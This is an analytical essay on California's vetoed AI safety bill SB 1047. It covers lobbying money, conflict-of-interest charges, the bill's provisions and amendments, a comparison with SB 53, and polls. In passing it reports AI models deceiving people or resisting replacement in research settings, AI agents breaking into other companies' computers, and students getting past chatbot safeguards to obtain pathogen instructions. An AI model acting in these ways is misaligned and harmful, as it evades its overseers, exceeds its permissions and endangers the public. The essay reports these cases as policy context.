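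CalMatters was less careful when it returned to the subject. *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026), a CalMatters analysis reprinted by Piedmont Exedra, said that Google had spent $10 million in 2024 "to defeat AI regulations and a bill to fund journalism". A reader could easily conclude that much of that money was spent fighting AI regulations.

The other opponents spent modestly on registered lobbying. OpenAI spent nearly $140,000 in California in 2024, its first year of lobbying there. In 2025 a16z spent $300,000, a record for the firm, so it must have spent less in the year of SB 1047. Meta spent nearly $366,000 on all its state lobbying in the quarter when the Assembly passed the bill. The Action Fund's lobbying fees were therefore in the same range as what some much richer opponents spent, even allowing for its work in Washington.

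But lobbying totals probably miss much of the campaign against the bill. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* describes a website, stopsb1047.com, where a16z gave Californians a form letter to send to their representatives. Y Combinator also had a letter from founders. Such campaigns rely heavily on the time and fame of partners at investment firms, which are hard to put a dollar value on.

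A closer comparison is possible in Washington, because companies and nonprofits both file quarterly lobbying reports. The table takes the safety groups' figures from Bordelon, the companies' figures from Axios (2024) and Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and an annual total from Bloomberg Government.

| Who | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
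| Center for AI Policy; Center for AI Safety | Close to $100,000 each | Federal lobbying, October–December 2023 |
| Anthropic | $220,000 | Federal lobbying, July–September 2024 |
| OpenAI | $430,000 | Federal lobbying, July–September 2024 |
| a16z | $450,000 | Federal lobbying, July–September 2024 |
| OpenAI | $1 million | Federal lobbying, January–March 2026 |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | Federal lobbying, January–March 2026 |
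| All federal lobbyists | Almost $130 million | Payments for AI-related work in 2025, for clients of every kind |

In 2024 OpenAI and a16z each spent more than four times what either safety group had spent in a quarter, and the largest technology companies spent more still. The last row probably includes some work on other subjects, since a client's filing gives one sum for all the issues it lobbied on. Counting lobbyists avoids that problem, but it counts someone who spends an hour a year on AI the same as someone who works on nothing else. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* found that the US Chamber of Commerce had 81 lobbyists on AI in 2023, and Microsoft had 60.

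### The 2026 elections

The sums grew much larger once the argument moved to elections. Cooper, a senior editor at The American Prospect, reported in June 2026 that Leading the Future had raised $125 million. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, put a16z's contribution at $50 million and Andreessen's own at $25 million. Meta set up its own committee in California with $20 million to support candidates who favour fewer AI rules.

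Cooper also reported that Leading the Future had spent $3.6 million opposing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had proposed strict rules for AI developers. That is slightly more than the Action Fund's total income in 2024.

The safety side now has a rich corporate supporter in Anthropic, which gave $20 million to Public First Action and, according to Cooper, is also associated with Jobs and Democracy PAC. Such groups can pass money to each other, so adding their totals might count some of it twice. All this spending came after SB 1047 was vetoed, so it can't help explain what happened to the bill.

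### What the money bought

The grants helped the safety side take part from the start. The center's staff had the time and expertise to help write a bill when Wiener wanted one, and the Action Fund then paid lawyers and lobbyists to support it. But Ball exaggerated when he wrote that legislators heard only from the safety side. Wiener told The Markup that his office had begun listening to people in the technology industry in autumn 2023, before he introduced the bill, and had amended it to apply only to major AI laboratories.

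Eleveld, a co-founder of the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, thought the industry had shaped the final text more than the sponsors had. He wrote that the technology lobby had "severely weakened" the bill by dismantling its requirements and enforcement. He was largely right about enforcement, since the amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty. But he overstated the damage to the requirements, because the safety protocol, the yearly audit and the ability to shut a model down all survived.

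Ball's other evidence of influence was Open Philanthropy's support for housing groups allied with Wiener. Kindora, a company that sells data on grants, lists $2,977,361 for California YIMBY from a related body, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. That is almost six times what Ball counted, so the tie was probably stronger than he knew. But Wiener also has ties to the other side. In June 2025, while he was promoting SB 53, Google gave $10,000 to a nonprofit at his request, and nobody seems to think this gave Google control over him. The housing grants were far larger, but inferring control over an unrelated bill from them has the same weakness.

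### What the public could see

Open Philanthropy was more transparent about the early fellowships than Skaggs's suspicion of a "mask" suggests. The 2022 programme carried the funder's name, and Open Philanthropy published a list of the fellows and their host organisations. Horizon's later money is harder to trace. According to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Horizon received $7.5 million through the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million through Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both manage donor-advised funds, which let a donor recommend gifts while the tax filing names only the manager. The stated purpose of the larger gift was "health", though the programme mostly trains people to work on AI and biotechnology.

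Legislators could easily find out who had sponsored SB 1047, because official analyses by the California Senate Judiciary Committee and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee both named the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The best evidence for the complaint about disclosure is that the Action Fund's own donors are much harder to identify. The parent charity's grants are public, but the Action Fund, its lobbying arm, received $3.5 million in contributions in 2024, and the public copy of its filing for that year withholds the donors' names, as the law allows.

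The industry's disclosure also had gaps. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024), companies did not have to report their third-quarter lobbying in California until 31 October. Newsom had vetoed the bill a month earlier. Google did not break down its spending by bill, so nobody outside the company knows what it spent against SB 1047.

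### Testing the capture charge

If the bill would have protected leading AI companies tied to the donors, those companies had reason to support it, or at least not to fight it. The table compares this prediction with the positions that The Markup, Astral Codex Ten and Pluribus News reported.

| Company | Why the charge predicts support | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leading company; Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to it in 2017 | Opposed the bill |
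| Meta | Leading company; Moskovitz co-founded Facebook | Opposed the bill |
| Google | Leading company | Opposed the bill |
| Anthropic | Leading company; ties to Open Philanthropy | Before the August amendments, offered support if the bill changed; afterwards, gave measured support |
| xAI | Hendrycks advises it | Its owner, Elon Musk, "tepidly endorsed" the bill |

The prediction fails for three of the five. Meta told Wiener that the bill would "deter AI innovation", and Google told lawmakers that it would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. OpenAI's case is the most awkward for the critics. KQED reported that it hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento that spring and was among the companies that lobbied against Wiener's bill. OpenAI was still a nonprofit in 2017, so the $30 million was a grant that bought no shares.

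Alexander thought this refuted the charge, but Anthropic and xAI behaved as one would expect if the charge were true. Musk's support has a simpler explanation, since he had called for AI regulation for years. Anthropic's founders, however, have pledged most of their wealth to charity, and some of that money may go to the movement's causes. If the bill had helped Anthropic, it might eventually have helped the groups that campaigned for the bill.

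Anthropic's demands don't look like those of a company trying to burden its rivals. It wanted legislators to drop the Frontier Model Division, an office that would have issued guidance on limiting harm and set up a process for accrediting auditors. Large companies often capture regulators by lending them staff and expertise, so a company planning to do that would have had a reason to keep the office. Anthropic might still have gained if its safety testing was more thorough than its rivals', since a law requiring tests would then have cost them more. That gain was probably small, because OpenAI, Google and Meta had already promised to run similar tests.

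### Costs for smaller companies

Critics responded to the companies' opposition by arguing that a large company may dislike a rule and still gain from it if the rule hurts smaller competitors more. Legal and auditing costs do not grow in proportion to a company's size, so they would burden a start-up more than Google. In its August letter, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would put "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" in the way of a competitive industry.

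The $100 million threshold greatly weakens this argument, because the bill would have applied only to developers rich enough to spend that much on training a model. If compliance cost such a company, hypothetically, $3 million a year, that would be at most 3% of what it spent training one model. The Assembly committee's analysis said that the bill "does not create exorbitant costs for startups seeking to train large models", and supporters told The Markup that it would leave out the vast majority of start-ups.

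A better version of the argument starts from developers' liability for what other people do with their models, which Midha (2024), writing for a16z, and Ball both objected to. Start-ups build products on open models that Meta and others give away. If the liability made Meta stop releasing its open Llama models, start-ups that had never trained a large model would have to pay for access to a closed one, and companies that sell that access, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, would gain customers. The threshold does not rebut this argument, because the harm would reach small companies through a large one.

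This version explains Meta's opposition and Anthropic's support, but it also implies that OpenAI and Google would welcome the bill, and they fought it. They may have thought that their own liability would cost them more than the extra customers were worth. In that case the bill would still have hurt start-ups, but it would not have benefited the leading companies on balance.

Alexander found that shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average after the veto, the same as the Nasdaq index. Prediction markets had given the bill a 33% chance of becoming law the day before, so the veto should have moved share prices by about a third of the bill's expected effect on each company's value. He used this to argue that the bill would not have devastated the industry. The result also suggests that investors did not expect the bill to bring Alphabet or Microsoft a large windfall.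 But a small effect would be undetectable in companies of that size, and OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares.

### Hendrycks's company and Li's

Two people on opposite sides of the dispute had a financial interest in AI companies. Hendrycks co-founded Gray Swan, an AI safety company, while he was helping to draft SB 1047. Ball pointed out that it might sell compliance services if the bill passed. The bill's yearly outside audits would have created demand for such services, though it is unclear whether Gray Swan planned to offer them.

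Ball wrote that Hendrycks announced his intention to divest from Gray Swan after Pirate Wires covered the company. Alexander first wrote that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million of equity in an AI company because "trolls" were using it to discredit him. After readers questioned this, Alexander explained in a note that he had confused Hendrycks's divestment from Gray Swan, which was worth nowhere near $20 million, with his statement that he had turned down $20 million in xAI equity. Alexander was an ally, and the only source for the xAI refusal is Hendrycks. But Ball and Alexander agree that Hendrycks had a stake that could have gained from the bill and that he moved to give it up once it attracted attention. It was careless of him to acquire the stake while he was working on the bill.

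Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor often called the "godmother of AI", opposed SB 1047 in an opinion article for Fortune. She argued that its required "kill switch", the ability to shut a model down, would effectively destroy open-source AI. The Assembly committee read the bill differently, saying that models people downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". A letter from members of Congress cited her article, as did Pelosi, who said Li was regarded as California's top AI academic. Li had also founded a billion-dollar AI start-up backed by a16z. According to a report that Alexander quotes, neither Fortune nor the congressional statements mentioned this.

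Other writers left it out too. Ball listed Li among the "academic researchers" who thought the bill unworkable, in the same essay that drew attention to Hendrycks's start-up. The Markup described her as a Stanford professor and a former chief scientist at Google Cloud, although it reported that another opponent, Ion Stoica of the University of California, Berkeley, had co-founded the AI company Databricks.

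An investment by a16z doesn't prove that Li was repeating its views, just as grants from Open Philanthropy don't prove that Hendrycks was repeating Moskovitz's. Li is an eminent researcher, and many academics opposed the bill. But Hendrycks's critics made his interest an issue while the bill was still in the Assembly, and he acted in response, whereas most readers of Li's article would not have known that she had an interest too.

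After the veto, Martin Casado, an a16z partner who had campaigned hard against the bill, told Fortune (2024), "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" He added that he should have a voice in the debate.

### Donors and journalists

The Dossier accused the Tarbell Center of paying for alarming articles about AI. Whether such a grant is a problem depends on whether the article discloses it and whether the funder has any say over the contents. The Associated Press set a useful standard in its article on AI lobbyists, which ABC News carried. A note at the end said that the Omidyar Network helps pay for the agency's AI coverage, that the agency alone is responsible for the content, and that it publishes a list of its supporters and the subjects they fund. The Omidyar Network takes an interest in AI policy but is not part of effective altruism. The Associated Press also published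 Nguyễn's report on SB 1047, which quoted both critics and supporters of the bill.

Lovely is the clearest case of a reporter with ties to the safety donors, having disclosed a grant from a fund that Open Philanthropy supports. Alexander presented Jacobin's coverage as a sign that socialists were warming to the AI safety movement, then admitted in a note that Lovely, who wrote the article he quoted, was an effective altruist. This weakens his point considerably, although he was right that Jacobin's editors still chose to publish the article.

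The bill's opponents, including Google, also pay for journalism. In August 2024, the month the Assembly passed SB 1047, Google agreed to give $55 million over five years to a new fund for California's local newsrooms and to continue $10 million a year in existing grants. It had threatened to withdraw those grants if a separate bill requiring it to pay for news became law. Such a threat gives publishers a reason to worry about offending Google, whatever their reporters think of AI.

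## Whether the provisions of SB 1047 depend on believing in AI doom

The final version of SB 1047, which the California Legislature passed in August 2024, never mentions extinction, existential risk or superintelligence. That would not have impressed Chau, who had called the bill's emphasis on bioterrorism a disguise.

Legislators used stronger language when they explained the bill. In June the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recommended it as a way to oversee companies whose AI systems might escape control and cause "human extinction", quoting an open letter by current and former employees of AI companies. The committee also noted that the legislature had endorsed the Asilomar Principles in 2018, six years before Wiener's bill. These guidelines, which came out of a 2017 meeting of AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers, treat the risks of AI as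 potentially catastrophic or existential.

If the critics were right, a reader would usually have to believe that AI might escape human control to find a provision of SB 1047 reasonable. But a reader might find it reasonable while believing only that people could misuse AI to do great harm, or that large companies should keep safety promises they have already made.

### Which models and which harms

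When the committee wrote its analysis, the bill would probably have covered no existing model. The most advanced ones used about a tenth of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, and the committee thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. Supporters therefore had to believe that larger models might soon have dangerous abilities that GPT-4 lacked. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold each year, but the $100 million cost threshold could have changed only with inflation or through the legislature.

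The definition of critical harm had four parts:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, when a model carries them out or gives precise instructions for them;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a crime if a person did it;
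- other harms of comparable severity.

The definition excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It did not specify how many deaths count as "mass casualties", a serious gap in a law that depends on the phrase.

The weapons and cyberattack clauses depend only on believing that people could misuse AI. The same committee collected some evidence for that belief in its September 2025 analysis of Wiener's next bill, SB 53. The committee reported that students in an MIT classroom exercise got past the safeguards of several chatbots and within an hour had identified four potential pandemic pathogens, with detailed instructions for making them. In 2022, researchers altered a drug-design system to search for toxic molecules, and in six hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons. Neither group made a weapon, so it is unclear whether a novice could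 have carried out the plans. The committee was more cautious about loss of control. It listed cases in which models had deceived people or tried to avoid being replaced, but noted that the cases came from research settings and that experts disagreed considerably about the danger.

### What companies would have had to do

SB 1047 would have required a developer to write a safety and security protocol before training a covered model. This plan for managing the model's risks had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests.

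In 2024 Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The Assembly committee agreed that the risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. This is a good defence of the protocol and the tests but a weaker one of the penalties and outside audits, because a company that promises to test its models has not promised to pay damages or open its files to an auditor.

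SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, the usual test in negligence cases. A company can meet that standard and still have an accident. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the company had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis, California already holds people responsible for injuries that result from a lack of ordinary care. The bill's new part was a list of duties that companies would have had to carry out before anyone was hurt.

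Auditors would have reported each year on whether a company had complied, and the company would have published a redacted version of the report. The bill required companies to have an auditor from January 2026 but did not require the state to issue binding rules for auditors until January 2027, so the first audits would have had to rely on "best practices". Someone with no view about AI could support audits because they think companies keep promises more reliably when someone checks.

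The Attorney General could have sued for a violation of any of these duties. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Courts could also have awarded damages and ordered a company to stop what it was doing.

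The whistleblower clause went further than the rest of the bill. It would have protected employees who told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model fell below the threshold and the employer had broken no law. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check who their biggest customers were, much as banks do. Supporting CalCompute, the public computing cluster, required no belief that AI is dangerous. A 14-member consortium would have planned it, but only if the legislature funded it.

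### Shutdown and autonomous conduct

Some provisions come closer to the idea of an AI that turns on its makers. One would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping a model's training and every copy under their control. This ability is also useful against ordinary faults and misuse, and the bill would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. But the requirement also covered models still in training, before the public could misuse them. People who worry about models becoming dangerous during training have a clear reason to want this. Others might reasonably see it as unnecessary but harmless, since companies can presumably already stop their own training runs.

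The third kind of critical harm also changed during the summer. In June it concerned a model "autonomously engaging" in conduct that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it. The final text instead described a model that "acts with limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and covered any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The new wording covers more crimes, and a reader no longer has to imagine a hostile superintelligence to see its purpose. If the damage were large enough, it could apply to an AI agent that breaks into other companies' computers to finish a task, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

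Developers would also have had to report a safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Such incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the "escape" of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. They also included theft and failed security controls, so most of the list would make sense for any valuable and dangerous technology.

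The passage closest to what Ball called the movement's "load-bearing ideas" is a less conspicuous clause on testing. It required the protocol to describe how the tests addressed the possibility that a model could be used to modify models or create another covered model in a way that might cause critical harm. This resembles the idea of an AI that repeatedly improves itself, but the phrase "can be used" suggests that a person is in charge, and the clause required only a description.

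The table gives the weakest belief that would make each provision reasonable, and marks the cases where the answer is doubtful.

| Provision | Weakest belief that supports it | Doubtful? |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for covered models | The costliest models are the likeliest to be dangerous | Yes: smaller models might be dangerous too |
| Critical harm from weapons and cyberattacks | People might misuse AI | No |
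| Critical harm from a model acting with little supervision | AI agents might do great damage that nobody asked for | Yes: this is a mild form of losing control |
| Safety protocol and tests | Companies should keep their promises | No |
| Tests for models that create other models | People might use AI to build dangerous AI | Yes: it also fits a fear of self-improving AI |
| Reasonable care and the ban on dangerous releases | People might misuse AI | No |
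| Full shutdown | Someone might have to stop a faulty or misused model | Yes: this hardly explains stopping one in training |
| Yearly outside audits | Promises need checking | No |
| Incident reports | The state should hear of thefts and serious failures | Yes: for the clause on autonomous behaviour |
| Enforcement by the Attorney General | Promises need penalties | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees may notice a danger first | No |
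| Checks on customers of computing clusters | People might misuse AI | No |
| CalCompute | Researchers need affordable computing power | No |

Even the doubtful provisions don't depend on expecting human extinction. But a reader who thought that no model would ever make it much easier to kill people or attack infrastructure would have seen the bill as a burden with almost no benefit. Many of the bill's critics were closer to that view than to arguing about whether AI would end the world.

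How much evidence lawmakers should have demanded before acting is a separate question. The 2025 committee quoted the *International AI Safety Report*, written by nearly 100 experts, on the "evidence dilemma" that early rules may prove unnecessary, but waiting for proof may leave it too late to prevent the harm. Regulators face the same dilemma in other areas, such as new drugs and chemicals.

### What the August amendments changed

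In July, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) told its clients that a developer's protocol would have to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The August amendments changed this standard to reasonable care. This matters because a company can more easily show how careful it has been than give assurance about a model whose behaviour nobody fully understands. Calvin explained the change similarly in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He worked for a sponsor of the bill and had reason to make the amendments look generous, but the final text supports his account of this change.

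Calvin also reported that developers could now face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. To someone who fears an irreversible catastrophe, this was a major concession, because a fine is no use afterward. It made the bill more like ordinary safety law. The amendments also removed shutting down or deleting a model from the remedies a court could order, although developers still had to be able to shut their models down.

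Other changes helped smaller companies and people who adapt open models. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data) would have had no duties as a developer. Developers could specify their tests before release instead of before training. The amendments also dropped a uniform-pricing requirement for developers and cloud providers that had little to do with safety.

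A few changes made the bill stricter. Auditors had to follow binding rules and faced penalties for misrepresentation. Companies had to publish their redacted protocols rather than only send them to the state. The exception for publicly available information narrowed to what an ordinary person could reasonably find. According to Calvin, it would no longer cover a model that combined obscure but public virology papers into a method for releasing a bioweapon.

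The state agency that took over the Frontier Model Division's main tasks had a Board of Frontier Models above it. The Assembly committee had proposed this board in June to supervise the Division, though Chau thought it was the Division under a new name. The August amendments enlarged the board from five members to nine. Only one seat was reserved for an AI safety expert, although Ball suspected that the movement hoped to run the regulator. Other seats were for a weapons expert and representatives of industry and the open-source community, and members could not have a financial interest in the companies they regulated.

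Several news outlets covered these changes. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported on 16 August that the amendments removed the perjury penalty and the planned Division and changed the legal standard. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) described the same changes three days later. TechCrunch put the weakening in its headline, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024), and quoted Wiener, who believed he had addressed the industry's core concerns. *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* (Crouse, 2024) mentioned the $10 million exception for fine-tuning.

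Descriptions after the vote were less exact. Ghaffary (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing 'severe harm'*, opened by writing that the bill required companies to "make sure" their technology didn't cause major harm. That is a guarantee, which is stricter than reasonable care and arguably stricter than the earlier wording. Opening sentences have to simplify, but this one leaned toward the opponents' complaint. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* got the change to reasonable care right but said the new board would write the auditing standards, when its job was to approve rules that the agency wrote. These are ordinary errors about a complicated bill, and none of them depends on religious language.

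### Objections that don't depend on the backers' beliefs

The California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should fall on the user who intends harm, because a developer cannot foresee or block every use of its model. The final text partly met this objection. Developers were not responsible for harms that their models did not "materially enable", and reasonable care does not demand perfect foresight. Product makers already face liability for some foreseeable misuse. But the bill also voided any contract that shifted the liability to customers, such as hospitals or banks, in exchange for access to a model. The best defense of this rule is that otherwise every company would put such a clause in its terms of service, and the duty would have no effect.

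The objection about open-source AI is harder to answer. The "kill switch" that Li feared is not the main problem, because developers did not have to stop copies outside their control. Only cluster operators had to be able to cut off customers, and only customers with enough computing power to train a covered model.

The difficulty was that strangers might alter a model after its release. The Assembly committee noted that fine-tuning can do this cheaply. OpenAI said its models began to change after about 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of extra training, while leaked and possibly unreliable figures put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion. By those figures, changing a model's behaviour takes about one 65-millionth as much text as the original training. Someone could remove a developer's safeguards from a published model for a few dollars.

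If the law holds the developer responsible for that, the safest course is not to publish, as Ball and Moran warned. The supporters' best reply is that the developer would have been responsible only for harms that the release materially enabled, which reduces the incentive not to publish but does not remove it.

The final text added to the uncertainty by counting a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this would leave out the cheap modifications that worried people most. It was probably a drafting mistake, because the protocol had to deal with modifications of every size, but a developer would have needed a court ruling to be sure.

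Newsom also objected in his veto message that the bill sorted models by size and ignored their use. A large model that answers customers' questions would have faced the same rules as one that helps run a power grid, while a small specialised model could have been exempt. The drug-design system that generated designs for 40,000 chemical weapons supports this objection, since it almost certainly cost far less than $100 million to train. Supporters could answer that a general model has no single use when its developer trains it, and that someone who wants help with a weapon can ask a customer-service model as easily as any other. They could add that size determined only who had to run the tests, while the ban depended on the risk found in testing.

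This answer holds for large models but leaves out small ones, and the fixed cost threshold would have widened the gap over time. If computing became cheaper, a model as capable as today's largest might cost less than $100 million and fall outside the law. The Assembly committee foresaw this and said the legislature might have to change the figure.

Some opponents thought that weapons and national security were matters for the federal government. Newsom disagreed, though he vetoed the bill. Under the bill, federal law prevailed in any conflict, and state auditing rules had to be consistent with guidance from federal standards bodies. States also regulate many dangerous products through their own safety and liability laws. The remaining worry is that each state might write different rules, which would be costly even if each state's rules were sensible. A federal law would be the best remedy,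 and supporters acted in California mainly because there wasn't one.

### How SB 53 compares

SB 53 became law in September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026 and describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of it. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called SB 53 a "weaker sequel". The table compares the two bills, using the Assembly committee's analysis and the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

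| Subject | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage for cyberattacks and unsupervised conduct | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident |
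| Models out of control | Crimes by a model under limited supervision | Certain crimes by a model without meaningful supervision; a model "evading the control" of its developer or user |
| Safety plan | A protocol that meets the duty of reasonable care | A published framework in which the company explains its own approach |
| Dangerous releases | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Required | Not required |
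| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None, but large companies must disclose how far outsiders took part in their tests |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of computing power, then 30%, plus damages | Up to $1 million |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who work on the risks | Employees who work on safety risks |
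| Cluster operators | Must check large customers | No duties |
| CalCompute | A consortium plans it, if funded | The same |

SB 53 keeps the provisions that depend least on believing AI is dangerous. A company must publish its safety plan, follow it and not lie about it. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented both SB 1047 and SB 53 as ways to codify voluntary commitments, a description that fits SB 53 better. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that without stronger tools the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The criticism is fair, because the drafters had dropped a requirement for audits starting in 2030.

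Yet SB 53 refers to loss of control more openly than SB 1047 did. Its findings list loss of control beside hacking and biological attacks, and large companies must explain how they manage the risk that a model used inside the company might get around oversight. Companies must also report incidents in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

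Some of this follows a report by a working group that Newsom appointed after the veto. The report warned that sufficiently capable systems might develop deceptive behaviour and get around their safety controls. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders. A person can therefore take the possibility of deceptive AI seriously and still reject SB 1047.

The law that replaced SB 1047 uses stronger words but imposes a narrower duty to report. It treats loss of control as a reportable incident in itself only if it causes death or bodily injury, whereas SB 1047 would have required a report when autonomous behaviour demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. A break-in like the one by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 might have been reportable under the vetoed bill but would be harder to fit under the new law.

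New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores sponsored in the state Assembly, became milder in a similar way. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to SB 53, with an emphasis on published safety plans. The law gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, as SB 1047 would have, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

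## Whether the religious language changed readers' judgments

Someone who reads SB 1047 clause by clause can find most of it reasonable without fearing extinction. But most people learn about a bill from a headline or a short report, and if that coverage calls its backers doomsayers or a cult, readers may turn against the bill without learning what it contains.

A brief search found no published experiment that compares support for an AI law between people given a report that uses "doomer", "cult" or "effective altruist", or that names the donors, and people given a plainer version. The evidence is therefore indirect. Pollsters asked thousands of people about SB 1047, but their published wording never said that a sect was behind it. Psychologists have studied how hostile labels and suspect motives affect readers, but on other subjects.

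### The polls on the bill

Nearly everyone who paid for a poll on SB 1047 had taken a side. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety commissioned the earliest, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for aggressive regulation to prevent AI catastrophes, polled Californians four times. It published the full results of its July survey (AIPI, 2024) and announced another from early August (AIPI, *Poll*). For the September poll reported in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, AIPI wrote the questions with Dean Ball, who opposed the bill.

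*California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reports a survey that Rosenblatt's firm, Bold Decision, carried out for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill. The only national poll in the table below again comes from the bill's supporters, in Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

Neither Rosenblatt's published memo nor David Binder Research's named the client. Garrison Lovely identified both clients in The American Prospect. A sponsor of the bill had paid for one memo and a leading opponent for the other.

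| Dates in 2024 | Who paid | Sample | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 800 likely voters in California | Supporters' only | 77% | Not given |
| 9 July | AIPI | 1,000 Californians | Both sides' | 59% | 20% |
| 4–5 August | AIPI | 1,000 California voters | Not given | 65% | 25% |
| 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely voters in California | Opponents' only | 28% | 46% |
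| Late August | AIPI | Not given | Both sides' | 70% | Not given |
| 11–13 September | Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 voters nationwide | Not given | 80% | Not given |
| 13–14 September | AIPI, with Ball | 1,018 likely voters in California | Both sides', in agreed wording | 62% | 25% |

The two August polls with opposite results took place within about a week of each other. Californians can't have changed their minds that quickly, so the difference must come mostly from the questions.

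Before mentioning the bill, Bold Decision told people that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. It then described SB 1047 as a law to create a state agency that would "determine how AI models can be developed". It said that "small startup companies" might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that some people thought companies would leave the state. It gave no arguments for the law.

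Denise Davis of the Chamber told Lovely that the question came directly from the bill's language on penalties. The bill did include the agency, the Frontier Model Division, at the time, and legislators dropped it later that month. But the part about small start-ups was misleading, because the bill applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model. Wiener said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". Even so, fewer than half of the people who read it said they were opposed, and 26% were neutral.

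David Binder Research described the bill to voters more favorably than a newspaper would have. It said companies would have to test "the next generation of most powerful AI systems" before release and add "reasonable safeguards" if a system could shut down the power grid or help create biological weapons. It mentioned no objections or costs. Support rose from 77% to 82% after people heard more about the provisions. A poll like this is useful for measuring how attractive the bill's aim is, but few voters would have heard only that side in the summer of 2024.

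The jointly worded poll is the most reliable of the seven, since Ball had good reason to reject a question that favoured the bill. The question mentioned safety protocols, audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the Attorney General. It then gave the opponents' worry that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry, and finally the supporters' worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Ending with the supporters' case might have helped them a little, but AIPI's July question ended with the opponents' case and produced a similar result, 59% to 20%.

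Surveys unrelated to the campaign point the same way. In a Carnegie Endowment (2025) survey of 1,601 Californian adults, conducted between 27 June and 24 July 2025, respondents wanted the government to make companies test their most advanced systems for safety and explain in detail how they would prevent harm. In Massachusetts, GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reported that most voters wanted the state to lead on AI safety standards rather than wait for Congress.

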